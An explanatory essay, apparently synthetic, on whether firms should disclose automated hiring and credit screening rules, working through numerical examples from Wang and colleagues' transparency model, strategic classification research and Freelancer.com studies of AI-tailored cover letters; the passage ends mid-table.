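# Disclosing automated screening rules to applicants: effects on welfare, fairness and gaming

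## What automated screening rules use and what can be disclosed

Automated screening uses a fixed procedure, usually software, to decide who gets a job interview, a loan or a public benefit. The procedure turns facts about each applicant, such as work history or past debts, into a score or directly into a decision. Many firms and public bodies that screen people this way keep the details secret. Fair Isaac Corporation does not publish the exact formula for its FICO score, which US lenders consult before they grant credit, in order to make scores harder for consumers to manipulate (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020, *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users*). Scholars of law, economics and computer science disagree about whether the law should require more openness, and the answer depends largely on what applicants would do with the information.

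Screening software is common in hiring but far from universal. SHRM, the US association for human-resources professionals, surveyed 1,908 HR professionals in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026* (the methodology note gives 1,722). Of these, 39% said their organisation used AI in personnel work, and 27% said it used AI in recruiting. Among employers with at least 5,000 staff, 60% used AI in personnel work. Large employers also receive the most applications, so the share of applicants who encounter screening software is probably higher than the share of employers who use it. SHRM lists screening and matching résumés among the most common uses of AI in recruiting. *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*, by Bramwell, reports a poll of 1,000 US hiring managers in which 35% named screening or ranking applications as a use. The poll deserves some caution because it comes from Resume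 Genius, which sells résumé-writing tools.

The figures for lending are less direct. *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Garvey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a worldwide survey, found that 54% of financial firms were at least piloting AI for credit risk modelling. The sample includes firms that do not lend, and a bank that models risk with AI may still leave the decision to a loan officer. *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025), a factsheet from the EU's banking regulator, the EBA, reports that 92% of EU banks use AI for some purpose and lists credit scoring among the uses. Lenders scored borrowers with simpler formulas long before they used AI, and surveys of AI may well miss those formulas.

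### A résumé score with three inputs

A hypothetical firm hires junior bookkeepers. It has the résumés of several hundred past hires and a supervisor's rating of each after one year. A program searches these records for résumé facts that are associated with good ratings, and weights each fact so that the weighted sum predicts the ratings as closely as possible. The firm sets a cut-off and interviews every applicant whose weighted sum reaches it. The whole procedure is the firm's decision rule, and the facts it uses are its inputs, which computer scientists call features. Suppose the program selects three inputs, and an applicant called Maria sends in her résumé.

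| Input | Weight | Maria's résumé | Maria's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping courses completed | 10 points each, up to 3 | 1 | 10 |
| Terms from the job advertisement that appear in the résumé | 4 points each, up to 5 | 2 | 8 |
| Years in the last job | 5 points each, up to 4 | 4 | 20 |
| Total | | | 38 |

The cut-off is 45, so Maria gets no interview.

The program looked only for facts that predict good ratings, regardless of why they do. The courses are a productive input, because someone who learns to reconcile accounts becomes a better bookkeeper. The terms from the advertisement are a proxy, an input that predicts the outcome only because it is correlated with something else. In the old records, most people who repeated the advertisement's terms had read it carefully, and careful people keep good books. Years in the last job are also a proxy, for reliability, and Maria cannot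 change them before the deadline. Wang and colleagues call productive inputs causal features and proxies correlational features.

Maria can reach the cut-off in two ways. One more course would bring her to 48, and two more terms from the advertisement would bring her to 46. The course is an improvement, a change that raises both her score and the quality the score is meant to measure. Copying the terms is gaming, because it raises the score and leaves her exactly as good a bookkeeper as before. (She could also invent a course. But she can do that under a secret rule as well, and the firm can ask for the certificate.)

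If Maria alone copies the terms, the firm hardly notices. If every applicant copies all five, they all get 20 points on that line, and it no longer helps the firm distinguish between them. A careless applicant with one course and three years in his last job, who would have had 25 points without the copied terms, now has 45. The rule's sorting, meaning how well it separates high-quality applicants from low-quality ones, has got worse, and raising the cut-off does not restore the lost information. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which Wang and colleagues quote as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The firm can gather new data and refit the weights, but applicants then adjust again. Wang and colleagues model this process as a game that settles when neither side gains from a further change.

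### Levels of disclosure

How much of this Maria can do depends on what the firm tells her. Disclosure duties, which are legal requirements to tell applicants something about the decision rule, can differ in how much detail they require.

The least a firm can disclose is that it uses a rule. Since October 2026, Connecticut has required companies to tell applicants when they use AI in hiring, as Giella (2026) reports in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*. Maria would learn that software scores her résumé, and she might choose a plainer layout or apply somewhere else. She could guess that courses count, since they matter for a bookkeeping job whoever reads the résumé, but she would have no reason to suspect that the terms from the advertisement count too.

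If the firm publishes the list of inputs, Maria learns the terms but not their weights. The legal scholars Cofone and Strandburg, in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (2019), argue that a list without weights leaves gaming difficult, because applicants cannot tell how the inputs combine. They add that banks and credit bureaus already disclose their inputs this way. The argument fails for Maria, because copying the three remaining terms takes her five minutes and is worth doing at any weight above zero. The missing weights instead discourage her from taking the course, which would take two months and might not be enough. So a list without weights can favour gaming over improvement, at least where a proxy is easy to change and the applicant can see which way to change it. The problem does not arise where every input is hard to fake. Canadian banks are open about how they assess mortgage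 risk, and Cofone and Strandburg see no gaming there, since the inputs are things like income, employment and liquid assets.

The firm could also name the outcome that the score predicts, here the supervisor's rating. Cofone and Strandburg think decision-makers should ordinarily disclose this, because applicants cannot change the choice of outcome and outsiders can ask whether it was sensible. Their example is a parole score that predicts rearrest when the parole board wants to know about violent crime. A supervisor's rating may likewise favor people the supervisor likes.

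Once the firm also publishes the weights and the cut-off, Maria can work out that she is seven points short and that two terms are worth eight, so she copies two terms and stops. But the same information can lead another applicant to improve. Daniel has already copied all five terms, has spent four years in his last job and has never taken a course. His score is 40, and he now knows that a single course will get him the interview. With only the list of inputs, he would have had to spend two months on the course without knowing whether it would be enough.

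All this is often harder than an example with three inputs and simple addition suggests. Many rules combine a large number of inputs in ways that their own designers cannot fully follow, and an applicant may have to change several inputs together before the score moves. Cofone and Strandburg therefore judge the threat of gaming by how hard it is to make all the necessary changes together, which can be difficult even when each input is easy to alter. They wrote this in 2019, and applicants now use AI to fit their résumés and cover letters to the job description, as Giella describes, which makes changes that consist only of wording easier.

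The firm can give each refused applicant the reasons for her own result, such as having completed too few courses, and the data it holds on her, instead of disclosing the general rule. She receives this information after the decision, and it mostly helps with her next application. It is particularly useful for finding mistakes. Suppose Maria had completed two courses and the software overlooked one. Her correct score is 48, and she should have had the interview. Published weights would have let her suspect an error, but her own record shows her where it is. Cofone and Strandburg think that showing people their own data will often create little risk of gaming. Giving reasons may be riskier, because refused applicants who compare theirs can work out much of the rule.

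Finally, the firm can disclose the rule only to a regulator or an auditor. Maria then learns nothing about the rule that she could act on. The auditor, who sees the weights and the records of many applicants, can check things that she cannot, such as whether the points for years in the last job count against people who took time off to raise children. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) distinguishes three audiences for disclosure (applicants, the public and competitors) and argues that each has a use for different information. The firm could publish error rates for different groups, for example, because they do not show an applicant how to raise her score.

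### Arguments for disclosure

An applicant who knows what counts can work on improving it. Cofone and Strandburg describe a would-be borrower who learns that a credit score depends on paying on time and keeping debts low relative to salary. She starts to pay on time and borrows less. She does this to get the loan, but it probably also makes her more likely to repay it, so the lender benefits too. Daniel's course is another example.

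Applicants are also well placed to notice errors, such as a number mistyped by a clerk or informal work missing from a government database, because they know their own histories. Sometimes the mistake is in the rule itself. Cofone and Strandburg imagine an employer who prefers tall people for stocking shelves. An applicant who is five foot one and learns of this preference can't change her height, but she can point out that the lower shelves also need stocking.

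A third argument concerns discrimination. A program that fits a rule to past decisions tends to reproduce any bias in those decisions. Cofone and Strandburg open their 2026 article with the example of Amazon, which built a CV-screening program that systematically put women at a disadvantage, and discovered the bias through its own tests. A woman rejected by such a program cannot tell from her own refusal whether the rule treats women worse than men. Someone who can see the inputs, or the results for many applicants, has a chance of finding out.

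According to the argument from respect, an institution that makes a decision of this weight about a person owes her an explanation, even if the decision was correct and she can change nothing. The privacy lawyer Marc Rotenberg, quoted by Wang and colleagues, calls knowledge of the algorithm "a fundamental right, a human right". Wang and colleagues find a similar idea in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which they describe as giving people subject to automated decisions a right to human intervention or to an explanation.

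### Arguments against disclosure

Firms often defend secrecy by arguing that their rules are their property. A lender that has paid for a better rule loses its advantage if competitors can copy it, and lenders who expect to be copied may not pay for better rules. When Consumers Union, a US consumer organisation, sought the scoring models of AIG, State Farm and two other insurers, the insurers argued that the models were trade secrets and that confidentiality served the public interest. According to Cofone and Strandburg, the insurers won, but how far the law should defer to such claims is still disputed.

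Another objection is that disclosure leads applicants to waste effort. If Maria and all her competitors copy the advertisement, and the firm raises its cut-off to match, they have all spent time on copying without becoming better bookkeepers. Copying takes only five minutes, but applicants may also pay for coaching or spend months earning a credential that teaches them nothing. The wasted time and money reduce welfare even if the firm hires the same people. Welfare here means the total gains of the firm and all applicants, minus what applicants spend on improvement and gaming.

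Gaming also damages the decisions themselves. If applicants who would do the job badly can easily make themselves look like those who would do it well, the firm must either hire worse people or pay for further screening, such as tests and extra interviews. The US Internal Revenue Service makes a similar argument for keeping secret both the formula that selects tax returns for audit and the scores it produces, saying that disclosure would help people evade tax undetected. Automation may make the problem worse, as Cofone and Strandburg concede. An interviewer who notices that every candidate has started to wear a suit can stop giving credit for suits, whereas software awards the same points until somebody changes it. One rule may also replace many interviewers, so a trick that works on it works on every application it scores.

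## A hiring firm that can publish its rule

In the bookkeeping example, the terms from the job advertisement stop being informative once every applicant copies them. But applicants who can no longer stand out by their wording may take more courses instead, and the firm may gain more from what they learn than it loses from the copying. Wang and colleagues model this possibility mathematically and conclude that a firm can profit from publishing its rule even when every applicant responds by gaming it. *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Economics* (Wang, 2024), a doctoral dissertation whose first chapter is a longer version of their paper, adds results on total welfare and on firms that can commit to a published rule.

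### The model

A firm hires at a fixed wage. Each applicant knows whether she is talented or low-talent, but the firm learns this only after she has worked there for a while. Until then, it sees two traits, each either present or absent. One is education, a productive input that costs talented applicants less than low-talent ones. The other is a proxy, such as wearing glasses (Wang's example), that happens to be more common among talented applicants. Anyone who knows what the proxy is can acquire it for almost nothing.

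| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| θ | Share of applicants who are talented | 0.5 |
| λ | Share of talented applicants who have the proxy under a secret rule (for low-talent applicants the share is 1 − λ) | 0.8 |
| α | What talent adds to a worker's value | 1.5 |
| β | What education adds to a worker's value | 0.4 |
| R | Wage | 1 |
| c_H, c_L | Cost of education for a talented and a low-talent applicant | varies |

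The firm earns the value of each worker it hires minus the wage. An applicant earns the wage if she is hired, minus the cost of education if she got one. An educated applicant the firm rejects therefore loses the cost of her education.

Under a secret rule, the applicants move first. They know that the firm uses education and some proxy for talent, and how well the proxy predicts talent, but they don't know which proxy it is, so they can only decide about education. The firm then looks at both inputs and hires. Under a published rule, the firm first announces its inputs. All applicants then acquire the proxy and decide about education, and the firm hires. In the main version of the model, the announcement does not bind the firm, which hires anyone it expects to be worth at least the wage.

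Wang and colleagues look for equilibria, outcomes in which nobody can gain by changing only her own behaviour and in which the firm's beliefs about who is talented fit what applicants actually do. They also restrict the numbers to cases in which the proxy matters, and the example satisfies all their restrictions:

- β < R < α. A talented worker is worth hiring without education, and a low-talent worker is not worth hiring even with it.
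- [θλ + (1 − θ)(1 − λ)]R/(θλ) < α < R/θ, which here means that α lies between 1.25 and 2. An uneducated worker drawn at random is worth 0.75, too little to hire, while one drawn from those with the proxy is worth 1.2.
- R − θα < β < R − θ(1 − λ)α/[θ(1 − λ) + (1 − θ)λ], which here means that β lies between 0.25 and 0.7. If everyone had education, the firm would hire a random applicant (worth 1.15) but would refuse one who it could see lacked the proxy (worth 0.7).

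### Why talented applicants respond to losing the proxy

Take 100 applicants, 50 talented and 50 low-talent, and suppose that education costs a talented applicant 0.5 and a low-talent one 1.1. If the rule is secret and no one gets educated, 40 of the talented applicants and 10 of the low-talent ones have the proxy, and the firm hires these 50 people. The 40 talented hires produce 1.5 each, or 60 in total, and the firm pays 50 in wages, so it earns 10, or 0.10 per applicant. A talented applicant has an 80% chance of getting the wage of 1, so she expects 0.8. A low-talent applicant expects 0.2.

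If a talented applicant took the education, the firm would hire her for certain. But she already has an 80% chance of being hired, so education would add only 20 percentage points, which are worth 0.2 to her. She won't take it, because it would cost her 0.5. A low-talent applicant would gain more, 0.8, because she starts from a 20% chance, but education would cost her 1.1.

Once the firm publishes the rule, all 100 applicants have the proxy. An uneducated applicant is now worth 0.75 on average, less than the wage of 1, so the firm hires none of them. A talented applicant without the education therefore has no chance of being hired, down from 80%. Getting it now gains her the whole wage, which exceeds her cost of 0.5, so she takes it. A low-talent applicant would also gain 1, but her cost is 1.1, so she does not. The firm hires only the 50 talented applicants, who are now worth 1.9 each, and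 earns 95 − 50 = 45, or 0.45 per applicant.

The proxy had already been helping talented applicants get hired, so education added little for them. Losing the proxy raises the value of education fivefold for the talented, from 0.2 to 1, and by only a quarter for the others. The firm's sorting also improves. With the secret rule, one in five of its hires was low-talent and it missed ten talented applicants; with the published rule it makes no mistakes. Wang and colleagues note in the abstract of the *Management Science* version that the algorithm's predictive power can increase when the firm makes it transparent.

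Publishing the rule leaves each talented applicant with 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 instead of 0.8, and each low-talent applicant with nothing instead of 0.2. Total welfare still rises, from 0.60 per applicant to 0.70, because the firm gains 0.35 while applicants lose 0.25 on average. This increase depends on c_H, the cost of education to a talented applicant. Wages cancel out, so total welfare is output minus spending on education, which is 0.60 under secrecy and 0.95 − 0.5c_H after publication. If c_H were between 0.7 and 1, talented applicants would still get the education and the firm would still profit from publishing, but total welfare would fall.

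### Cheaper and dearer education

With a published rule, applicants take education if it costs them less than the wage, and the firm hires those who take it. Depending on the costs, that is everyone, only the talented, or nobody. With a secret rule, an outcome in which nobody takes education requires c_H ≥ (1 − λ)R and c_L ≥ λR, which in the example means c_H ≥ 0.2 and c_L ≥ 0.8. The table gives the results for four pairs of costs, with the figures for the firm and for total welfare per applicant in the pool.

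| Cost of education (talented, low-talent) | Rule | Firm | Talented applicant | Low-talent applicant | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 1.1 | Secret | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| | Published | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 0.3, 0.9 | Secret | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| | Published | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| 0.3, 0.4 | Secret | 0.3375 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.6125 |
| | Published | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
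| 1.2, 1.5 | Secret | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| | Published | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With costs of 0.3 and 0.9, publishing the rule leaves the firm unable to sort applicants, because they all end up with both the proxy and the education. The firm still gains, because every worker is now worth 0.4 more. Under the paper's condition, the firm gains when β exceeds θλ(α − R) − (1 − θ)(1 − λ)R + R − θα, which is 0.35 here. Applicants all get jobs but are worse off, because they spend a lot on education and much of that spending only keeps them level with each other.

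Costs of 0.3 and 0.4 violate the condition for an outcome without education, because 0.4 is less than 0.8, so the firm's profit of 0.10 is the wrong baseline for this pair. Under secrecy, all talented applicants take the education, and so do 37.5% of the low-talent ones. The firm hires every educated applicant who has the proxy and a quarter of the educated applicants who lack it. Low-talent applicants who take the education therefore have a 40% chance of being hired, which exactly covers their cost, so they have no reason to change. The firm earns 0.3375, more than twice what it earns after publication. The secret proxy is valuable to the firm here because education costs too little to separate the two groups well.

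Wang assigns moderate costs like these to a different outcome, in which half of the talented applicants take the education, no low-talent applicant does, and the firm hires everyone who has it. The firm would then earn 0.225. But this outcome is not stable, because a low-talent applicant could take the education at a cost of 0.4 and be certain of a job, leaving her with 0.6, while doing nothing gives her an expected 0.175. She stays uneducated only if her cost is at least 0.825, so an inequality in the derivation appears to point the wrong way. Wang names this region as the one where both the firm and the applicants can gain from publication. Under the outcome that does satisfy the stated conditions, however, the firm always loses there, and no pair of costs in the main model makes both sides better off.

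With costs of 1.2 and 1.5, nobody takes the education under either rule. Publication removes the proxy without replacing it, so the firm stops hiring altogether. This result is extreme, since a real firm would probably test or interview applicants, but it shows how much the case for publication depends on a productive input that at least the talented can afford.

A disclosure duty makes a difference only if the firm would otherwise keep its rule secret. With costs of 0.5 and 1.1, or 0.3 and 0.9, the firm would publish its rule without a law, and applicants would be worse off as a result. With costs of 0.3 and 0.4, a duty reduces the firm's profit but benefits applicants by more than the firm loses. With costs of 1.2 and 1.5, it leaves everyone with nothing. The model therefore provides a case for a duty where education is cheap and against one where it is prohibitively expensive. Wang warns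 more generally that the European right to an explanation may not improve the welfare of the people it is meant to help.

### Several equilibria under secrecy

The gain of 0.35 in the first row of the table depends on an assumption about what applicants expect of each other. With costs of 0.5 and 1.1, a secret rule also permits an equilibrium in which all talented applicants take the education and no one else does. If the firm expects this, it treats every uneducated applicant as low-talent and ignores the proxy. A talented applicant who skipped the education would then get no job, so she pays for it. The firm earns 0.45, a talented applicant 0.5 and a low-talent one nothing, exactly as after publication. (In a third equilibrium, half of the talented take the education.)

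To choose between equilibria, Wang first uses a standard test called the intuitive criterion to remove any that rest on implausible beliefs about a person who does something unexpected. Wang then picks the equilibrium that gives both kinds of applicant the most. This is the outcome without education, which gives one kind 0.8 instead of 0.5 and the other 0.2 instead of nothing.

This convention is reasonable, but the result depends on it, because publishing the rule would change nothing if applicants and the firm had settled on the second equilibrium. Wang justifies the convention on the grounds that applicants move first under secrecy. Yet elsewhere the dissertation describes applicants as many people who do not coordinate, and it is not obvious how they would all arrive at the equilibrium that suits them best. A firm could check its own records to see which equilibrium it is in. If its talented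 applicants already take the education, it has little to gain from publishing.

### A stronger proxy and a better pool

Wang and colleagues find that a better proxy can give a firm more reason to publish its rule. Suppose education costs the talented 0.25 and the others 1.1. If 70% of the talented and 30% of the others have the proxy, education is worth 0.3 to a talented applicant under secrecy. This is more than it costs her, so she takes it, and the firm earns 0.45 whether or not it publishes. If the proxy is better, so that 80% of the talented have it, education is worth only 0.2 to her under secrecy. She stops taking it, and the firm's profit falls to 0.10. Publishing the rule would restore the lost profit.

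A better proxy can also make publication worse for the firm. With costs of 0.3 and 0.9, publication makes everyone take the education, so the firm loses more by publishing when the proxy is better. With the proxy at 90%, the firm would earn 0.175 under secrecy and still only 0.15 after publication, so it would keep the rule secret.

The last of the four main results is that publishing becomes more attractive to the firm as the share of talented applicants rises, because hiring everyone then hurts it less. If the talented make up 60% of applicants instead of 50%, again with costs of 0.3 and 0.9, the firm's gain from publishing rises from 0.05 to 0.14. Wang finds this effect only in the part of the model where publication moves everyone from no education to full education. Where only the talented respond, the firm prefers to publish whatever the mix of applicants.

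### Firms that bind themselves

So far the firm has only named its inputs. Suppose it can also publish the probability with which it will hire an educated applicant, and must keep to it. If education costs talented applicants 0.3 and low-talent applicants 0.9, the firm does best by promising jobs to 90% of those with education. A low-talent applicant would then pay 0.9 for an expected 0.9, so she doesn't get the education, while the talented still do. The firm earns 0.405 instead of 0.15, even though it turns away a tenth of a group in which everyone is worth hiring. It needs some way to bind itself to the promise, because once the applications are in, it would rather hire all the educated applicants.

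With costs of 0.3 and 0.4, applicants seemed to gain from compulsory publication. But a firm that must publish, and can bind itself to its rule, would promise jobs to only 40% of educated applicants. It would earn 0.18, which is less than under secrecy but more than the 0.15 it gets by naming only its inputs. A talented applicant would end up with 0.1 and a low-talent one with nothing, and total welfare would be 0.23, against 0.6125 under secrecy. Wang proves more generally that a firm never does worse by binding itself, and that applicants do worse when it uses this power to keep low-talent applicants out. Requiring a firm to publish its inputs is therefore a different policy from requiring it to publish and follow its complete hiring rule.

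Wang also relaxes three assumptions. If the proxy is costly to acquire, publication does less damage and the firm favors it at least as much as before. If applicants are wrong about how well the secret proxy predicts talent, the firm still prefers to publish at some costs, and at more of them when applicants overrate the proxy. If the firm can lower the wage, it still gains from publishing wherever it gained before. With costs of 0.5 and 1.1 and the wage cut to about 0.75, roughly the lowest the model allows, the firm would earn 0.225 under secrecy and 0.575 after publication. Talented applicants would then keep only 0.25 after paying for the education.

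The model has only one firm. Carnegie Mellon University's *Firm Managers May Benefit from Transparency in Machine-Learning Algorithms* (2022), a summary for managers, lists competition and privacy among the reasons for secrecy that the study does not address. Other employers would presumably value the education too, so applicants might benefit more from it than the model allows, but a competitor could also copy the published rule. The model also leaves out bias and errors in applicants' records, two of the main reasons for wanting disclosure.

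### Applicants who guess

The comparison between secrecy and publication assumes that a secret proxy stays secret, but Wang does not assume that applicants know nothing about it. One reading of the 80% and 20% in the dissertation is that all applicants try many easy-to-adopt proxies at once, and talented applicants find the right one more often. On that reading, applicants are already guessing, and the model assumes that their guesses never improve.

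When no one has education, each talented person the firm hires because of the proxy earns it 0.5, and each low-talent person costs it 1. The proxy is therefore useful only while more than twice as many talented as low-talent applicants have it. At the start the ratio is 40 to 10. If ten more low-talent applicants find out what the proxy is, the ratio becomes 40 to 20 and the firm's profit is gone. One coaching firm or a popular forum post could be enough. The firm can switch to another proxy, but while low-talent applicants are learning about the old one, the firm has the drawbacks of publication without the main benefit, because talented applicants who still trust the proxy have no reason to take the education.

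Computer scientists study how applicants learn about a rule and how that affects its accuracy. The field of strategic classification designs decision rules for people who may alter their own data. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) traces the field to a 2016 paper by Hardt and colleagues. Its standard version assumes that applicants know the rule exactly. This has an advantage for the firm, although it sounds like the worst case, because the firm can predict what applicants will do and allow for it.

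Suppose every bookkeeping applicant can easily add exactly eight points to her score. If all of them know the rule, the firm can raise its cut-off from 45 to 53 and interview the same people as before. (This does not work for the copied terms, where those who start with fewer terms gain more points.) If the rule is secret and only some applicants guess it, no cut-off selects the same people. A firm that uses 53 refuses an applicant with an honest score of 50 who guessed nothing, while one that uses 45 interviews an applicant with an honest 40 who guessed right. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) cites a general result that, in the standard setting, the best rule for applicants who game is as accurate as the best rule for applicants who don't.

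*Strategic Classification in the Dark*, a 2021 paper by Ghalme and colleagues, considers applicants who do not know the rule. Hikri and Rosenfeld describe its central point as being that applicants' uncertainty about the rule can leave the firm uncertain about how they will respond. The two cut-offs above illustrate this difficulty. Shao and colleagues group the paper with studies in which people imitate and learn from one another.

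Shao and colleagues measure how much secrecy hurts a firm by the number of mistakes it makes while learning which rule to use. Applicants arrive one at a time. Each can change her data in certain ways, but none of the changes affects whether she is qualified, so all of them are gaming. After each decision the firm learns whether it was right and may revise its rule. If the current rule is public, an applicant who cannot reach an acceptance has no reason to change anything, and the firm sees her true data. If the rule is secret, she responds to an average of past rules in which each older rule counts γ times as much as the one after it, much as college applicants look at last year's cut-offs. She may then alter her data in a way that the current rule does not reward, and the firm learns from the altered data.

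The paper proves that, in the worst case, secrecy multiplies the number of mistakes by 1/(1 − γ) or by k_in, depending on the situation. If γ is 0.9, the first factor is 10. The second is the number of different starting profiles that can end up looking the same. If five different honest résumés could all become the same edited résumé, k_in is 5. The paper also gives a learning method that limits the increase to the product of the two, ignoring minor factors.

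These bounds apply to the least favourable sequence of applicants and to firms that do not randomise, so a typical firm may lose much less. The loss also arises only while the firm is learning which rule to use. Shao and colleagues assume that at least one rule available to the firm classifies everyone correctly once applicants respond to it. A firm that used this rule from the start would make no mistakes, even if it kept the rule secret, because applicants could infer the current rule exactly from past ones. This weakens the usual defence of secrecy, since applicants can learn a fixed rule by observing past decisions in enough detail, and if the firm keeps changing the rule, they respond to the wrong one.

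### Publishing a range of possible rules

A regulator has many options between full secrecy and full disclosure. Hikri and Rosenfeld study a firm that publishes a set of possible rules, including the real one, where the law limits how large or how varied the set may be. Their example is a company that announces a coding interview on either problem-solving or the fundamentals of algorithms, without saying which. An applicant who is good at both doesn't need to know which it will be, but someone who knows only one of them must either prepare for the other or risk being tested on it.

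Applicants in this model are assumed to be cautious, meaning that an applicant changes her data only if the change gets her accepted under every rule in the set. Adding rules to the set can therefore only make guaranteed acceptance harder to reach. Fewer applicants will try, and the qualified ones who want to be certain must put in at least as much effort as before.

A moderate amount of vagueness is usually best for the firm. Too little lets unqualified applicants game their way in, and too much also discourages qualified applicants whom the rule would otherwise miss from altering their data. With a well-chosen set of rules, the firm can even be more accurate than if nobody could alter their data. Each rule in the set is a weighted sum with a cut-off, like the bookkeeping score, so on its own it can only separate accepted from refused applicants with a straight line. Several such rules together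 mark out a region with corners. Qualified applicants near the region move into it, while unqualified ones further away stay where they are, and the firm's single straight line then separates the two groups better than it could have before.

The effect of vagueness also depends on which part of the rule the firm leaves vague. If the firm publishes the weights and gives only a range for the cut-off, the paper finds that the effect is limited. A cautious applicant who hears that the cut-off lies between 45 and 55 will treat it as 55. Naming several quite different rules, or giving a range for each weight, affects different applicants differently and gives the firm more control. With no legal limit, a firm could announce its rule together with the exact opposite. The announcement would be truthful but useless, because no change of data satisfies both rules and so nobody would change anything.

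The result on accuracy assumes, as Shao and colleagues do, that an applicant's quality is fixed. In their model, preparing for the interview makes nobody a better programmer, although they mention in their example that it might help some people improve. When preparation does improve applicants, the caution that stops gaming also stops improvement. Daniel, who needed one course to reach the cut-off of 45, would not take it if the firm announced a range of 45 to 55, because 50 points would no longer guarantee him an interview. In Wang and colleagues' model, the firm's whole gain from openness comes from applicants who invest in improving themselves.

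## Which inputs an employer uses when applicants write with AI

In the models so far, applicants respond to a published rule while the firm keeps using the same inputs. But a firm can also use other inputs when its proxy stops working. AI writing tools give some idea of what employers do then, because they have made one popular proxy almost effortless to change. A tool that tailors applications to the job advertisement will put all five of the advertisement's terms into Maria's résumé, even if she doesn't know they count. For this input, the tool has much the same effect as publishing the rule, without any law requiring disclosure.

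### Tailored applications before and after AI

Two studies use data from Freelancer.com, an online marketplace where employers post short jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a written proposal. The employers read the proposals themselves, so neither study has data on automated screening rules.

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) examine about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, which drew 2.7 million applications. To measure how tailored each proposal was, they had a language model score it on nine questions, such as whether the writer had read the details of the job and avoided boilerplate. They measured effort by the time between opening the job post and applying, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT. In that period, a proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored helped an applicant as much as lowering the bid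 by $26 (bids ranged from $30 to $250). Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because more tailored proposals tended to take more effort and applicants who made more effort were more likely to complete the job. After ChatGPT, employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted who would complete the job. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, the more tailored ones tended to take less effort.

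*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) looks more closely at that tool, which writes a cover letter at the click of a button. The data cover 5.8 million bids on 114,244 jobs over eight months of 2023. The platform introduced the tool in April of that year only for workers on certain membership plans, so the study can compare workers with and without access. It measures tailoring by the keyword overlap between the letter and the job post, much as the bookkeeping firm counts terms from its advertisement. Access to the tool raised tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations, and actual use raised it by 1.31. Workers who had previously written the most generic letters gained the most.

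Employers reacted within a month. The link between tailoring and callbacks (private messages from the employer to an applicant) fell by 52%, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. The link between callbacks and a worker's reputation score, which the platform calculates from past jobs and reviews, grew 22% stronger, but the link between reputation and offers showed no clear change. These are before-and-after comparisons, and GPT-4 came out a month before the tool, so the tool may not be the only cause. This hardly matters for the question of which inputs employers use, since both made tailoring easier.

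Applicants who wrote their own letters also gained less from tailoring them. The effect of tailoring on callbacks fell by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for letters written without it. Employers who had hired on the platform before discounted tailoring by about half, while newer employers discounted it by just over a quarter.

The two studies suggest different levels of harm. Cui and colleagues find no change in the number of hires, the share of jobs completed or wages, though they follow the market for only five months after the launch. Galdin and Silbert simulate a market in which proposals carry no information, and find that employers hire workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. What employers can still see, including reputation, explains only about 3% of the estimated differences in ability. Employers end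 up no worse off, because the weaker workers they hire also charge less, and total surplus falls by just 1%. Both data sets end by mid-2024, and writing tools have improved a great deal since.

An earlier experiment suggests the opposite. In *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires*, van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton (2023) report an experiment run on a large online labour market in the summer of 2021. Half of 480,948 new jobseekers, chosen at random, got software that pointed out mistakes in spelling, grammar and style while they wrote their profiles, which serve as résumés there. Among jobseekers whose profiles the platform approved, those with the software were 8% more likely to find work (95% confidence interval 3% to 13%). Employers' private ratings averaged 8.84 out of 10 for workers with the software and 8.835 for workers without it. If good writing had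 mainly been a sign of ability, workers with the software should have received lower ratings. The researchers conclude that better writing helps employers to see what an applicant can do. The experiment cannot show whether the extra hires came at the expense of other applicants.

These findings are compatible because the tools helped with different parts of the application. The 2021 software corrected sentences that jobseekers had written themselves, using their own facts. The 2023 tool supplied the content, which could make applicants appear to have read the job post carefully. Clearer sentences help employers understand what an applicant has done, but employers learn less about how much effort she put into the application when a tool can supply the content.

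### How much weight a gameable input deserves

The employers on Freelancer gave tailoring less weight once it had lost much of its value. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) conclude that a firm that can commit in advance to how much weight it gives an input should give it less than its own data will later seem to justify.

In the model, each applicant has a natural quality, which is the level the input would have without gaming, and a gaming ability. In the simplest case, the two are unrelated. The firm announces how much weight the input gets. Applicants then raise the input by the weight times their gaming ability, so a heavier weight produces more gaming. The firm wants its score to match natural quality as closely as possible.

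Suppose that natural quality and gaming ability each have a variance of 1. If the firm gives the input a weight of β, the input's variance is 1 + β², of which natural quality contributes 1. At a weight of 1, natural quality and gaming ability each account for half of the variance. At a weight of 0.5, natural quality accounts for 1/1.25, or 80%. After the firm corrects for the average amount of gaming, its average squared error is (1 − β)² + β⁴.

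| Weight on the input | Share of the input's variance due to natural quality | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignore the input) | 100% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 0.31 |
| 0.59 (best) | 74% | 0.29 |
| 0.68 (where refitting stops) | 68% | 0.32 |
| 1 (right if nobody games) | 50% | 1.00 |

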